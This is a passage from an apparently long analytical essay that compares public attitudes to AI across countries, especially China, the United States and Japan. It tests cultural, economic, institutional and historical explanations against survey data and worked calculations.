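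Ge and colleagues measured views of the self in one sample and wishes about AI in another, so they can't show that the people with interdependent views are the ones who want connection with AI. Their African American respondents offer a partial check, because they answered in the same language and on the same survey platform as the European Americans. Earlier research suggests that African Americans combine independent and interdependent views of the self. As the theory predicts, the African Americans in this study fell between the other two groups in how much they wanted connection with AI, but they did not differ significantly from European Americans in how much they wanted control over it.

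Data quality is a smaller problem. A third of the Chinese recruits failed the attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans. The Chinese sample was also younger and 70% male. The differences remained when Ge and colleagues included everyone who failed the checks, and when they controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI.

Social media posts also suggest that Chinese and American users differ in how connected they feel to AI. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) compares about a million online discussions of chatbots and voice assistants. Chinese users tended to treat these products as a source of pleasure and wrote about them mostly positively, while American users saw them as tools and were ambivalent. Like the earlier evidence, these findings concern attitudes toward products.

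Road cameras are a harder test, because people can't opt out of them and the AI works for an authority. *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 601 questionnaires, about 200 each from China, Europe and the United States. Respondents rated three systems on seven-point scales. In the first, human operators watch the footage. In the second, AI detects violations and identifies the people and vehicles involved, and officers act on its reports. The third adds public shaming by showing the offender's face, name and ID on a roadside screen.

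Chinese respondents accepted both AI systems significantly more than Europeans or Americans did. Yet people in all three regions liked the human operators best and public shaming least. A theory that Chinese people simply want less control over AI would not predict that they also prefer human operators.

Familiarity, rather than views of the self, may explain the higher Chinese acceptance. China already uses facial recognition and public screens to expose jaywalkers, so some respondents may have been rating something they knew. The sampling is also weak. Wang and colleagues recruited partly by asking participants to pass the survey on, and offered it only in English and Chinese, so many Europeans must have answered in a foreign language.

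Japan is the hardest of the four places to explain by interdependence. If interdependence made people comfortable with AI, Japanese respondents should resemble Chinese ones, but in the 47-country trust survey they were among the least willing to trust AI. Ge and colleagues discuss Japanese films and beliefs but surveyed no one in Japan.

The results from Taiwan make the explanation look even weaker. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people in Taiwan averaged 5.11 on the statement that we risk losing control over our lives to AI, close to the American average of 5.27 and almost a point above mainland China's 4.20. Taiwan and the mainland share a written language and much of their family tradition, but they have different governments and presses. The lower average in mainland China is therefore probably due to something that Taiwan doesn't share.

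### Uncertainty avoidance

The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on several dimensions of culture, and researchers often use these scores to explain attitudes to technology. One dimension, uncertainty avoidance, is the extent to which people in a country feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations. Because the future of AI is very uncertain, people in countries with high scores should worry about it more.

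Hofstede calculated the scores from questionnaires that employees of IBM filled in around 1970. He used three answers: whether employees thought company rules should never be broken, how many planned to leave within five years, and how often they felt nervous at work. The formula is

score = 300 − 30 × (rule answer) − (percentage planning to leave) − 40 × (stress answer),

where both answers are averages from 1 to 5, and low numbers mean strict attachment to rules and frequent stress. A country with averages of 2.5 and 3.0, where 30% planned to leave, would score 300 − 75 − 30 − 120 = 75. None of the three questions mentions technology or danger. China was not in the original data, so its score is a later estimate.

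The next table shows the scores alongside the share of adults who told Pew in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Country | Uncertainty avoidance | More concerned than excited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 112 | 47 |
| Poland | 93 | 37 |
| Japan | 92 | 28 |
| France | 86 | 35 |
| Spain | 86 | 39 |
| Hungary | 82 | 33 |
| Italy | 75 | 50 |
| Germany | 65 | 29 |
| Netherlands | 53 | 34 |
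| United States | 46 | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 35 | 39 |
| China | 30 | – |
| Sweden | 29 | 31 |

Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scores do not predict concern about AI across the twelve countries with data on both, where the rank correlation is about 0.03. Japan's score is twice the American one, but its share of worried adults is little more than half the American share. IT-Online lists the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece as the countries where worry is most common, and their scores range widely, from 46 to 112.

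Among the ten European countries alone, the rank correlation is about 0.4, with Greece near the top on both measures and Sweden near the bottom. Ten countries are too few to rule out chance, but the idea may have some merit within Europe. It also fits the figures on trust better than those on worry, since Japan has a high score and low trust in AI, while China has a low score and high trust. It does not fit the United States' figures on either trust or worry.

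Even a strong correlation between countries would not show that anxious people fear AI. Inferring something about individuals from national averages is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), although immigrants were more often illiterate than other residents (+0.12). This happened because immigrants had settled in states where the rest of the population could read. Hofstede warned against applying his scores to individuals, because the answers to his three questions correlate only when one compares countries. Among employees of the same nationality, those who feel nervous are no more attached to rules than their colleagues.

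*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, first published in 2024) surveyed 500 people in each country, matched to the population by age and gender. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States (above 64) and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China (below 53).

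Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scores are 85 for Turkey and 92 for Japan, but only 40 for India. Two of the three least fearful countries, Turkey and Japan, therefore have high scores, while two of the three most fearful, India and the United States, have low ones. Of these five countries, only China fits the theory.

Dong and colleagues proposed instead that people fear AI in a job when it seems to lack the character the job demands. For each job, participants rated how strongly a good jobholder should show each of eight traits: warmth, sincerity, tolerance, fairness, competence, determination, intelligence and imagination. They also rated how strongly AI could show each trait at its full potential. The researchers then counted the traits on which AI reached the required level. If a participant wanted a judge to be very fair but thought AI could be only moderately fair at best, fairness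 would not be counted.

Fear was about one point lower out of 100 for each trait that AI matched. Matching explained 0.4% of the differences in fear among individuals. It explained 40% when the researchers averaged the answers for each job in each country, because averaging cancels out most of the other influences on a person's fear. The theory therefore predicts the average fear of a job in a country far better than it predicts how a particular person feels.

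The match between traits and fear ran in the expected direction in 17 of the 20 countries, all but China, Japan and Turkey. Dong and colleagues point out that chance alone should produce a few exceptions among 20 countries, and that matching may matter less where people are hardly afraid. Still, the explanation fails in China and Japan, which are among the places where negotiators would most want one.

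They also checked whether fear correlated with national income, the rule of law, religiosity, the strictness of social norms or five of Hofstede's dimensions, which included individualism but not uncertainty avoidance. No correlation was significant for any of the six jobs. But with only 20 countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant, and the test would miss a true correlation of 0.5 nearly four times in ten. A dominant cultural dimension is therefore unlikely, but modest ones are still possible.

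*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* summarizes a study by S. Wang (2025) that also combined a 20-country survey with Hofstede's dimensions. The study found that age, gender and education explained most of the differences in attitudes to AI. Men, younger people and the better educated were more positive.

Dong and colleagues measured fear of AI in human roles. This fear overlaps with concern about loss of control mainly for AI judges, which were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries. Someone may fear an AI judge because it has power over people, or because it seems to lack mercy. The matching model predicts much less fear of AI judges than people reported, so something besides missing traits must be involved.

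### Shinto, Buddhism and friendly robots

Many people attribute Japan's supposed ease with AI to religion and fiction. In this account, Christianity separates beings with souls from things without them, while in Shinto and Japanese Buddhism a spirit may live in any object, so a talking machine is less of an affront in Japan. In American films such as *The Terminator*, machines rise up against humanity, while Japanese children grow up with Astro Boy, a robot hero, and Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a boy with his problems.

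*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) traces versions of this story to Yamamoto (1983), who credited Confucianism, and Kaplan (2004), who argued that Japanese culture separates the natural from the artificial less strictly. The paper adds that Japanese comics have evil robots, but these often fight good ones, so the conflict is not between machines and people.

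The literature review *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024) still attributes Japan's positive view of AI mainly to the place of robots in everyday life. It adds that the Japanese have little fear for their jobs because they see AI as a complement to human work, especially in elderly care.

Bartneck and colleagues tested the belief directly by giving 467 people from seven countries a questionnaire with 14 statements about robots, such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions." About half the participants came from universities and the rest from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more negative attitudes. It leaves out Mexico, where only 21 people took part.

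| Country | Interacting with robots | Robots' influence on society | Robots and emotions | Share from Aibo communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 | 63% |
| United Kingdom | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 | 50% |
| Japan | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 | 60% |
| Netherlands | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 | 32% |
| Germany | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 | 38% |
| China | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 | 55% |

Americans were less negative than the Japanese on all three scales, which is hard to reconcile with explanations that contrast *The Terminator* with Astro Boy. The Japanese were the most uneasy about robots and emotions, even though a belief in spirits inside objects should have made them more comfortable with that subject. But the study doesn't show that the Japanese dislike robots. They minded talking to robots significantly less than Germans or Chinese did, and the gap between them and the Americans on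 that scale could be due to chance.

Some of these differences come from who took part. Members of the Aibo communities were more positive than other participants, and they made up 60% of the Japanese sample but only 38% of the German one. In an earlier study, *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005) found that the Japanese were significantly more concerned than others about what robots might do to society, and suggested that people who see more robots also know more about their shortcomings.

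People may hide their feelings about robots or be unaware of them, so psychologists use the implicit association test, in which people sort words and pictures with two keys as fast as they can. Someone who is quicker when robots share a key with weapons than when humans do presumably links robots with weapons. One study compared staff at an American and a Japanese university. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots and linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. In another study, with 669 Japanese and Dutch participants, the Japanese gave more positive answers in the questionnaire, but the implicit test showed no such difference.

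So Japanese people may have learned to speak more kindly of robots without feeling more at ease with them. Their survey answers would still reflect the kinder language, but would be a weak basis for predicting how they would react to a serious AI accident.

There is even less evidence that Japanese people are relaxed about AI itself. In *AI Pessimism in Japan* (2026), the Sasakawa Peace Foundation uses the 2024 Ipsos poll to show that Japanese answers resemble those of several Western countries and contrast sharply with the optimism elsewhere in Asia. Contrary to Frimpong's summary, surveys find high anxiety among Japanese workers about losing jobs to AI. In a 2023 poll, nearly 70% of people in Japan wanted the development of AI bots to be regulated. Only about 19% of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 30% to 55% in the other countries for which the OECD had comparable data.

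The foundation suggests a bleak economic outlook, low trust in institutions and lack of experience with AI as explanations, and doesn't mention religion or cartoons. It acknowledges that pessimism may also be a reason people don't use AI.

The explanation based on Japanese religion and robot stories could still be right if the Japanese are pessimistic about AI's economic effects but calm about rogue machines. Pew's finding that only 28% were mainly concerned is compatible with that, but there is hardly any evidence for it, because the best comparison of fears about existential threats and loss of control did not include Japan. A researcher could put those questions to a Japanese sample and ask the same people about their religious practice and the stories they grew up with. If the explanation is right, those who pray at shrines or love robot comics should be calmer than the other respondents.

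### Perceived risk and the family cushion

A cautious person may see more danger than others do, or see the same danger and mind it more. Elke Weber and Christopher Hsee separated these two possibilities in a 1998 study of students in China, the United States, Germany and Poland. The students stated the highest price they would pay for various risky investments and judged how risky each one was. In a simple version of the model behind the study,

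price = expected return − *b* × perceived risk,

where *b* is how much a person dislikes the risk she perceives.

Suppose an investment returns 100 yuan on average, and a Chinese and an American student both have a *b* of 2. The Chinese student puts the risk at 10 and offers 80 yuan. The American puts it at 25 and offers 50. Someone who saw only the prices would conclude that Americans are more timid, although both students dislike risk equally.

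In broad terms, Weber and Hsee found that Chinese students offered more for investments than American students did, mainly because they judged them to be less risky. In all four countries, most students would pay less for an option they considered riskier, and the proportion was nearly the same in each.

This distinction matters in negotiations over AI. If two nations dislike danger equally but disagree about how dangerous AI is, shared tests, joint research or an accident could bring their views closer. If one of them minds catastrophe less, better evidence would change little. Unlike the explanation based on friendly robots, this one applies to loss of control as well as to products, because people judge the likelihood and severity of both.

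A comparison of Germany and China offers a rough test on AI. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* reports how 52 people from Germany and 60 from China rated statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "destroys many jobs", for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers converted all ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

Chinese participants rated the risk at 3.5 on average, and German participants rated it at 18.4. Across the statements, a one-point increase in risk lowered the overall value by 0.46 points in China and 0.34 in Germany. So the Chinese participants perceived less risk but gave it at least as much weight, as Weber and Hsee would have predicted.

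However, lower perceived risk explains only a small part of the Chinese optimism. The average overall value was +19.7 in China and −11.9 in Germany, a gap of almost 32 points. The difference in perceived risk accounts for five to seven points, depending on which country's weights one uses, and the difference in perceived benefits for another seven to ten. More than half of the gap remains unexplained by either. Even when a development's risks and benefits were both rated at zero, Chinese participants valued it about 20 points more highly than Germans did. This could reflect a general liking for technology or a habit of giving favourable ratings.

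The study is too small to show much about particular dangers. Each participant saw only 15 of the 71 statements, so on average about 13 Chinese and 11 German participants rated each one. With so few ratings, chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference between the two countries' averages only if the difference is nearly 50 points, and among 71 statements, chance alone will produce a few differences that large.

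The two statements most relevant to this comparison produced opposite results. German respondents rated humans losing control of AI as far riskier than Chinese respondents did (70 against 7), but they rated AI destroying humanity as less risky (−21 against +14). Germans are unlikely to regard the end of humanity as fairly safe. Some may have rated how likely it was, and others may have answered without much thought.

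The participants were also friends, colleagues and relatives of the research team, or people reached through those contacts. Most were young and well educated, and the Chinese group had many more women. The researchers used country as a stand-in for culture and measured no cultural values. They did include a standard scale of general attitudes to AI, on which the two groups did not differ significantly. They cite a study by Sindermann and colleagues (2022), which found that a Chinese sample accepted AI more than a German one but did not fear it less.

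Weber and Hsee suggested that people in China perceive less risk because their families and friends act as a cushion. Someone who loses money can expect help from relatives, so the same loss does less damage. In a 1999 follow-up, they found that Chinese students took more risks than Americans with investments, but not with medical or academic decisions, where relatives can't take over the loss. The number of people students could ask for help accounted for much of the difference.

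Family support could matter for fears about jobs. A programmer in Chengdu whose parents own a flat and whose cousin runs a shop may find losing a job less frightening than a programmer in Ohio with a mortgage and no relatives nearby. But a family can't protect its members from a disaster that strikes them all at once. If family support were the main reason people in China worry less about AI, the gap between China and the United States should be widest for fears about jobs and smaller or absent for fears about catastrophe.

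The nine-country survey shows the opposite. Americans agreed more strongly than Chinese respondents with the statements about job losses (by 0.56 points), existential threats (0.70) and losing control over our lives (1.07). This is an imperfect test because the statement about jobs concerns effects on society, not how badly the respondent would be hurt. Still, a mechanism that works through money can hardly explain why the gap is largest on loss of control, where money helps least.

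### Divisions within countries

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky rejected the idea that each nation has its own attitude to risk. In *Risk and Culture* (1982) they argued that people choose which dangers to fear, and that they choose those that support their preferred way of organizing society. Later work on this cultural theory usually distinguishes four outlooks, all of which exist in every country:

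- **Egalitarians** distrust powerful organizations and fear technologies that make them stronger.
- **Individualists** value free enterprise and worry more about regulation than about new products.
- **Hierarchists** accept risks that competent authorities have approved, and fear disorder.
- **Fatalists** think that they can do little about danger, so they pay it less attention.

The theory predicts that people will differ in what they fear about AI as well as in how much they fear it. Egalitarians would worry that a few companies will use AI to dominate everyone else. Hierarchists would worry about AI systems escaping the authorities, which is close to what safety researchers call loss of control. They might support strict rules as readily in Beijing as in Brussels. Fatalists would resemble the people in Asterisk's essay on China who queue to install an AI agent because they believe nobody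 can stop the technology.

The theory also suggests that learning about a technology can divide people. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in 2009 with more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little about nanotechnology. Those who received no information did not divide clearly along cultural lines. Among those who read a balanced account of its risks and benefits, people with individualist and hierarchical values became more favourable and people with egalitarian values more worried. American opinion on AI may be dividing in a similar way. Between 2023 and 2026, as AI became more prominent, concern about the end of humanity rose among liberals and stayed level among conservatives.

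Most of the variation in attitudes to AI lies within countries. Dong and colleagues created 20 artificial countries by drawing people at random from their whole sample. The variance of average fear between the real countries was 13 to 37, depending on the job, compared with 1 to 4 between the artificial ones, so the national differences are real. But individuals differ far more. Averaging 500 people divides the individual variance by 500, so a typical variance of 2 between the artificial countries implies an individual variance of around 1,000. The between-country share of the total variance is therefore only about 1% to 4%.

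The gap between China and the United States is larger than most, but knowing which of the two countries someone is from would still help very little in guessing how worried they are. When the averages of two equally large groups differ by *d* standard deviations, the share of variance between the groups is *d*² / (*d*² + 4). The gaps are about 0.4 standard deviations on existential threats and 0.6 on losing control, so nationality accounts for about 4% and 8% of the variance, respectively.

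These shares don't prove Douglas and Wildavsky right. Much of the variation within countries is noise, since people answer a single question partly by mood and guesswork. People also differ by age and education, not only by worldview. When researchers have measured the four outlooks directly, the outlooks have rarely explained more than about a tenth of the differences in how people perceive risks. The questionnaires also come from American and European research, and a question about free enterprise may not identify people with the same outlook in China.

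A small difference between averages can still matter in politics, because it can change which side has the majority. By the rough estimate given earlier, 68% of Americans but only 43% of Chinese internet users agreed that we risk losing control over our lives to AI. That view would win a referendum among the first group and lose one among the second. But international agreements don't depend on referendums in China, and seldom do elsewhere, so the prevailing outlook among the officials who negotiate them may matter more.

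## Explanations from income, institutions and history

People in Taiwan answer questions about losing control to AI more like Americans than like people in mainland China, despite their cultural ties to the mainland. Taiwan and the mainland differ in income, government, press freedom and what happened to their workers in the 1990s. Any of these differences could explain national attitudes to AI at least as well as culture does, if it also fits attitudes in the United States, Europe and Japan.

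### National income

Worry about AI is more common in rich countries. Morning Consult's *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 19 markets, including China, with about 1,000 adults in each. Respondents said whether AI was a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their country, and the firm averaged the answers for each country. Developed countries generally had higher averages. The United States ranked second highest and China second lowest.

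Morning Consult suggests that people expect language models to automate mostly white-collar work, which makes up a larger share of jobs in rich countries. This explanation is consistent with the finding that higher-income Americans are more likely than other Americans to see AI as a threat, even though they use it more. The Chinese result is less certain than the American one because some Chinese respondents may have read a question about threats to their country as one about China's strength.

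Part of the income gradient comes from people who have no opinion yet. In Pew's 2026 survey, a median of 25% of adults were not sure what AI would do to jobs, and TechSpot reports that in Thailand and the Philippines more people were unsure than expected fewer jobs. The International Social Survey Programme asked how worried people were that machines and AI would take over many jobs within ten years. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports the results for 29 countries, not including China. Filipinos were the most likely to be worried, at about 82%, compared with 68% of Americans and 43% of Finns. A poor country can therefore look undecided on one question about jobs and highly worried on another.

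Missing opinions matter less for Pew's question about daily life. In 2025, 19% of Indian respondents were mainly concerned. Excluding those who chose none of the three answers raises that share to about 25%, which is still half the American share.

Income does not help explain differences among rich countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, the least worried country (South Korea, 16%) and the two most worried (the United States and Italy, 50% each) are all rich. On Morning Consult's measure, Japan and South Korea were less fearful than other developed countries, while South Africa was among the most fearful despite being much poorer. Income might explain some of the gap between China and the United States, but not the gap between Japan and the United States or between Germany and Italy.

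Rich countries also use AI a lot, but using it probably isn't what frightens people. In Gallup's 37-country survey, countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". But according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), individuals who used AI more often usually trusted it more and felt better about it. This is another case where national averages are misleading if applied to individuals.

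In that survey, negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine, which have little in common economically. A Gallup scientist suggested to Gault that people who are already worried or stressed may react more negatively to AI as a result, but said the data couldn't separate this from a reaction to AI itself.

### Trust in companies and governments

People who distrust the companies building AI have a reason to fear it, whatever they think of the technology itself. Morning Consult measured net trust in the technology industry, the share of people who trust it "a lot" or "some" minus the share who trust it "a little" or "not at all". People in countries with lower net trust tended to fear AI more. Trust in the industry fell during 2024 and early 2025, particularly in developed countries.

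Trust in institutions can explain some cases that income can't. Biały and colleagues cite a comparative study in which support for AI was highest in India (84.5%), Singapore (82.7%) and Taiwan (80.1%), and lowest in France (43.4%), the Czech Republic (53.0%) and Poland (53.9%). Singapore is one of the richest places in the world and India is poor, but researchers link high support in all three Asian cases to trust in institutions. They link low support in the three European countries to distrust, economic insecurity and ethical concerns.

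Trust in government also differs between the most and least concerned countries. Poushter and colleagues found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Indians were among the least concerned about AI, and Greeks and Americans among the most.

Differences between American parties give a rough indication of how much trust in regulation matters. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. Roser reports that in June 2026, 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats were mainly concerned about AI. An 18-point gap in trust therefore accompanied a seven-point gap in concern. If the same ratio applied between countries, the 45-point gap in trust between India and the United States would correspond to a gap of about 18 points in concern, but the actual gap is 31. The ratio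 would also make Greece about nine points more concerned than the United States, but it was three points less concerned.

This calculation gives a high estimate of trust's effect, because it assumes that trust alone explains the difference in concern between Republicans and Democrats. The party gap in concern is probably also new, since Pew published the 2026 figures under the headline that Democrats are "now" more worried. If trust in the current government drives concern, an election could change how concerned people are.

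In Japan, low trust in institutions helps to explain the lack of enthusiasm for AI better than it explains the low level of concern, perhaps because distrust can stop people from welcoming a technology without making them afraid of it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes low public trust in government, business, NGOs and the media, and argues that this distrust extends to AI because the government and large companies promote it. Japan had a similar experience with its national identity card, which the government pushed despite persistent public criticism. Institutional distrust fits the Japanese reluctance to trust AI and the finding that only 16% were mainly excited about it, but not the finding that 28% were mainly concerned, a low share for a rich country.

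A survey taken at one time also can't show whether trusting AI companies leads people to enjoy using AI, or enjoying AI leads them to trust the companies that make it.

### Jobs, growth and Japan's shrinking workforce

The best evidence that the job market matters comes from changes within the United States. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives figures by age group, and the table shows the percentages for 2024 and 2026.

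| Age | AI will lead to fewer jobs | Change | More concerned than excited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61 → 73 | +12 | 39 → 55 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66 → 74 | +8 | 47 → 51 | +4 |
| 65 and over | 58 → 63 | +5 | 59 → 59 | 0 |
| 50–64 | 69 → 72 | +3 | 56 → 47 | −9 |

The more a group's pessimism about jobs grew, the more its general concern about AI grew. If the two were unrelated, four groups would rank in the same order on both only once in 24 times. Young people may have become more concerned about AI for another reason and then started to expect job losses as well, but they are also the ones looking for entry-level work.

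In some countries, people fear for jobs without being generally concerned about AI. South Koreans are as likely as anyone to expect job losses, but few are mainly concerned about AI. China's youth unemployment rate is close to 17%, according to Asterisk, but its public is one of the most positive about AI.

A related explanation, that people expect good things from new technology if their own lives have improved along with it, fits some countries better than others. It would fit China, and also Japan, where the Sasakawa Peace Foundation lists a bleak economic outlook first among its reasons for pessimism about AI. But Americans are more worried than Germans or the Japanese, even though the American economy has grown faster than those of Japan, Germany and Italy since the 1990s. Support for AI is also low in Poland, which has had one of the fastest-growing economies in Europe over the same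 period.

Japan is also ageing, and its employers are short of workers. The Japanese should therefore be relaxed about automation, since an AI system that drives a lorry takes no one's job if there is nobody to drive it. In one respect they are relaxed. Bautista and colleagues found that people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and surgery performed by robots.

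But the theory is about jobs, and Japanese workers do fear losing theirs. One study cited by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation found that this fear was stronger among younger workers and those on non-standard contracts, who are easier to replace even when workers are scarce overall. South Korea is also ageing very fast, and three quarters of its people expect fewer jobs. Italy has one of the world's oldest populations, and half of Italians were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, compared with 29% of people in Germany, whose population is also old.

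An ageing population can increase concern about AI, because older people are more worried in most countries. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* reports that in Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. If a tenth of the population moved from the younger group to the older one and took on its views, the national figure would rise by four points. Labour shortage may reduce concern somewhat in Japan, but it can't explain the Japanese results by itself. A survey comparing Japanese lorry drivers and care workers, who are scarce, with office clerks would test its effect much better.

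### Chinese layoffs and the last bus

The most detailed historical explanation concerns China. Until the 1990s, most urban workers there belonged to a *danwei*, or work unit, which provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare as well as a wage. People were born in its clinic, went to its school and often married a colleague. Many of these work units were state enterprises that began losing large amounts of money once they had to compete in a market. In 1997 the government decided to keep the strategic enterprises and let the others merge, restructure or collapse, under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency".

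More than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, according to Asterisk. The north-east, China's old industrial heartland, suffered most. In Tiexi, a district of Shenyang, 80% of industrial companies stopped production and half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. Chinese has a special word for these layoffs, *xiagang*, which literally means stepping down from one's post.

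The state tried to help by setting up re-employment centres, giving tax breaks to firms that hired the unemployed and introducing a minimum income for city residents. But there was too little money, and it often went missing. In one case, an official embezzled the subsidies of 556 workers. New jobs mostly went to graduates and young migrants from the countryside, while the people who needed them were in their forties and fifties and had industrial skills.

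Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001, and the region's population doubled. Because some people were visibly getting rich, many concluded that those who weren't had only themselves to blame. Villagers in the north-eastern province of Liaoning told Xiang Biao, the anthropologist behind the "last bus" idea, that they looked down on neighbours who had failed to find well-paid work abroad.

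People still feared being left behind after the layoffs ended, and the fear moved from one opportunity to the next. In Xiang's words, "every bus is the last bus". Around 2000 the opportunity was learning English, and tens of thousands of people gathered in stadiums to shout English phrases together. In the 2010s it was computer programming, and now it is AI.

An example with invented numbers shows how this fear can look like enthusiasm. Suppose an accountant in Shenyang expects AI to arrive whatever she does. She expects to end up 10 points worse off than today if she learns to use it, because her pay will fall, and 40 points worse off if she doesn't, because she will lose her job. Learning AI is worth 30 points to her, so she pays for a course, installs the latest agent and tells a pollster that AI products do more good than harm. She would still prefer a world without AI, but the usual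 survey questions don't cover that preference.

An American accountant with the same expectations might think that voters or unions could still stop the technology, and so call it harmful. On this account, the two differ in how much control they think ordinary people have over economic change. Asterisk similarly argues that American calls to regulate or pause AI assume that someone can still steer it, an assumption that Chinese workers in the 1990s had no reason to make.

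The explanation persuasively describes why people rush to adopt AI, but it doesn't fit some comparisons between countries. Poland also lost its state-run economy. Its unemployment rate rose from almost nothing in 1989 to about 16% in 1993, and strong growth followed. If living through mass layoffs and then a boom made people embrace each new technology, Poles should be enthusiastic about AI, but they aren't. Something else must have made the Chinese response different, perhaps the state's message that change is inevitable or the lack of any legal way to vote against it.

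Age also counts against this explanation. The workers who lost their jobs in their forties are now around 70, and according to Morning Consult, older people and rural residents in China are more wary of AI than others. The layoffs may have made them cautious, but in that case their fear appears in surveys as wariness rather than enthusiasm. Their wariness may also have nothing to do with the layoffs, since older and rural Americans are more wary too.

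### The case that the enthusiasm is sincere

A simpler explanation is that many Chinese people like AI because technology has improved their lives. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 km of it in 2025, compared with 8,500 km in the whole EU in 2023. The number of private cars rose from one million in 1992 to almost ten million in 2002. Hundreds of millions of people went straight from cash to paying by phone, including many who had never had a bank card. Someone who has seen all these changes by the age of 45 could expect AI to be useful without being driven by a hidden fear.

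Mobile payments are convenient, but Asterisk points out that people who refuse them can't pay in most shops, so both sides can cite them as evidence. China's high rate of AI use is just as ambiguous. Gallup found that people who use AI frequently worry about it less, but couldn't tell whether experience had reassured them or whether people who were less worried to begin with were more willing to try it.

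Where the two readings make different predictions, the survey results mostly support the view that Chinese optimism about AI is sincere. Chinese respondents expected fewer job losses than Americans did, and in the nine-country survey they were the most hopeful that AI would help humanity. People who adopt AI out of fear should be pessimistic about that. The Chinese public most likely includes many sincere optimists, many frightened adopters, and many people who are both hopeful and afraid.

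Comparing regions within China would be a useful test of the two explanations. If enthusiasm for AI comes from visible gains, it should be stronger in the Pearl River Delta than in the north-east. If it comes from the "last-bus" mentality, a fear of being left behind, people in the north-east should be at least as keen, and more of them should say they would slow AI down if they could. The last-bus explanation is harder to test if the mentality has since spread to the whole country, as its supporters believe.

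### State media and censorship

A government that controls the press can make a technology look safer than it is. Chinese schools teach every pupil that the Qing dynasty closed the country off, missed the industrial revolution and was defeated by foreign powers as a result. Officials still use a saying that Mao Zedong adapted from Stalin, "those who fall behind get beaten", and urge people to seize new opportunities. In 2019 a leading state newspaper warned that "when the era discards you, it will not even say goodbye". In January 2026 state media remade a 1999 hit song celebrating Windows 98 as an advertisement for AI and robots.

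Censorship may also affect which lessons people in China draw from the past. According to Asterisk, television dramas celebrate those who prospered in the 1990s, while censors have removed most records of the layoffs. People who hear mostly success stories are likely to expect the next upheaval to turn out well.

That is evidence of censorship about the layoffs, though, not about AI. The authorities have published at least some bad news about AI, such as warnings about OpenClaw. Propaganda doesn't always work, either. The new version of the song was not a hit, and listeners kept playing the original. To show that censorship lowers concern about AI, researchers would have to find accidents or layoffs that the censors suppressed, and compare people who heard about them anyway with similar people who didn't.

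A calming effect of the mainland's media could explain the Taiwanese results, but so could Taiwan's higher income and elected government. A media effect is therefore plausible but untested.

News can also raise concern. Gault notes that Americans have heard a series of warnings from company insiders that AI could end all life, and stories about swarms of AI agents "breaking containment". Some of the gap between the two countries may therefore come from what Americans read. That would explain why American liberals' fear of extinction has risen so quickly, but not general concern, which was no higher in June 2026 than in 2023.

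### How quickly opinion has changed

Deep cultural habits change slowly, so a rapid change in opinion must have another cause. In 2021, 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2026, 52% were. Most of the rise happened in a single year:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (%) | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
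| More excited than concerned (%) | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Pew worded the question differently in 2021, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explaining what they were. Roser mentions this change, but it can hardly explain the rise, since the share barely changed between 2021 and 2022 and jumped only afterwards. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022.

Young people reaching adulthood can't account for the increase either, so millions of adults must have changed their minds. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, and those who came of age after 2021 make up roughly 8% of adults. Even if all of them were mainly concerned and nobody else had changed their mind, the national figure would have risen only to about 42%.

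The age pattern reversed just as fast. In 2023, Americans aged 50 to 64 were 17 points more likely than those under 30 to be mainly concerned about AI. In 2026, they were eight points less likely. Both groups grew up in the same country, and each has the same views of the self as it had three years earlier.

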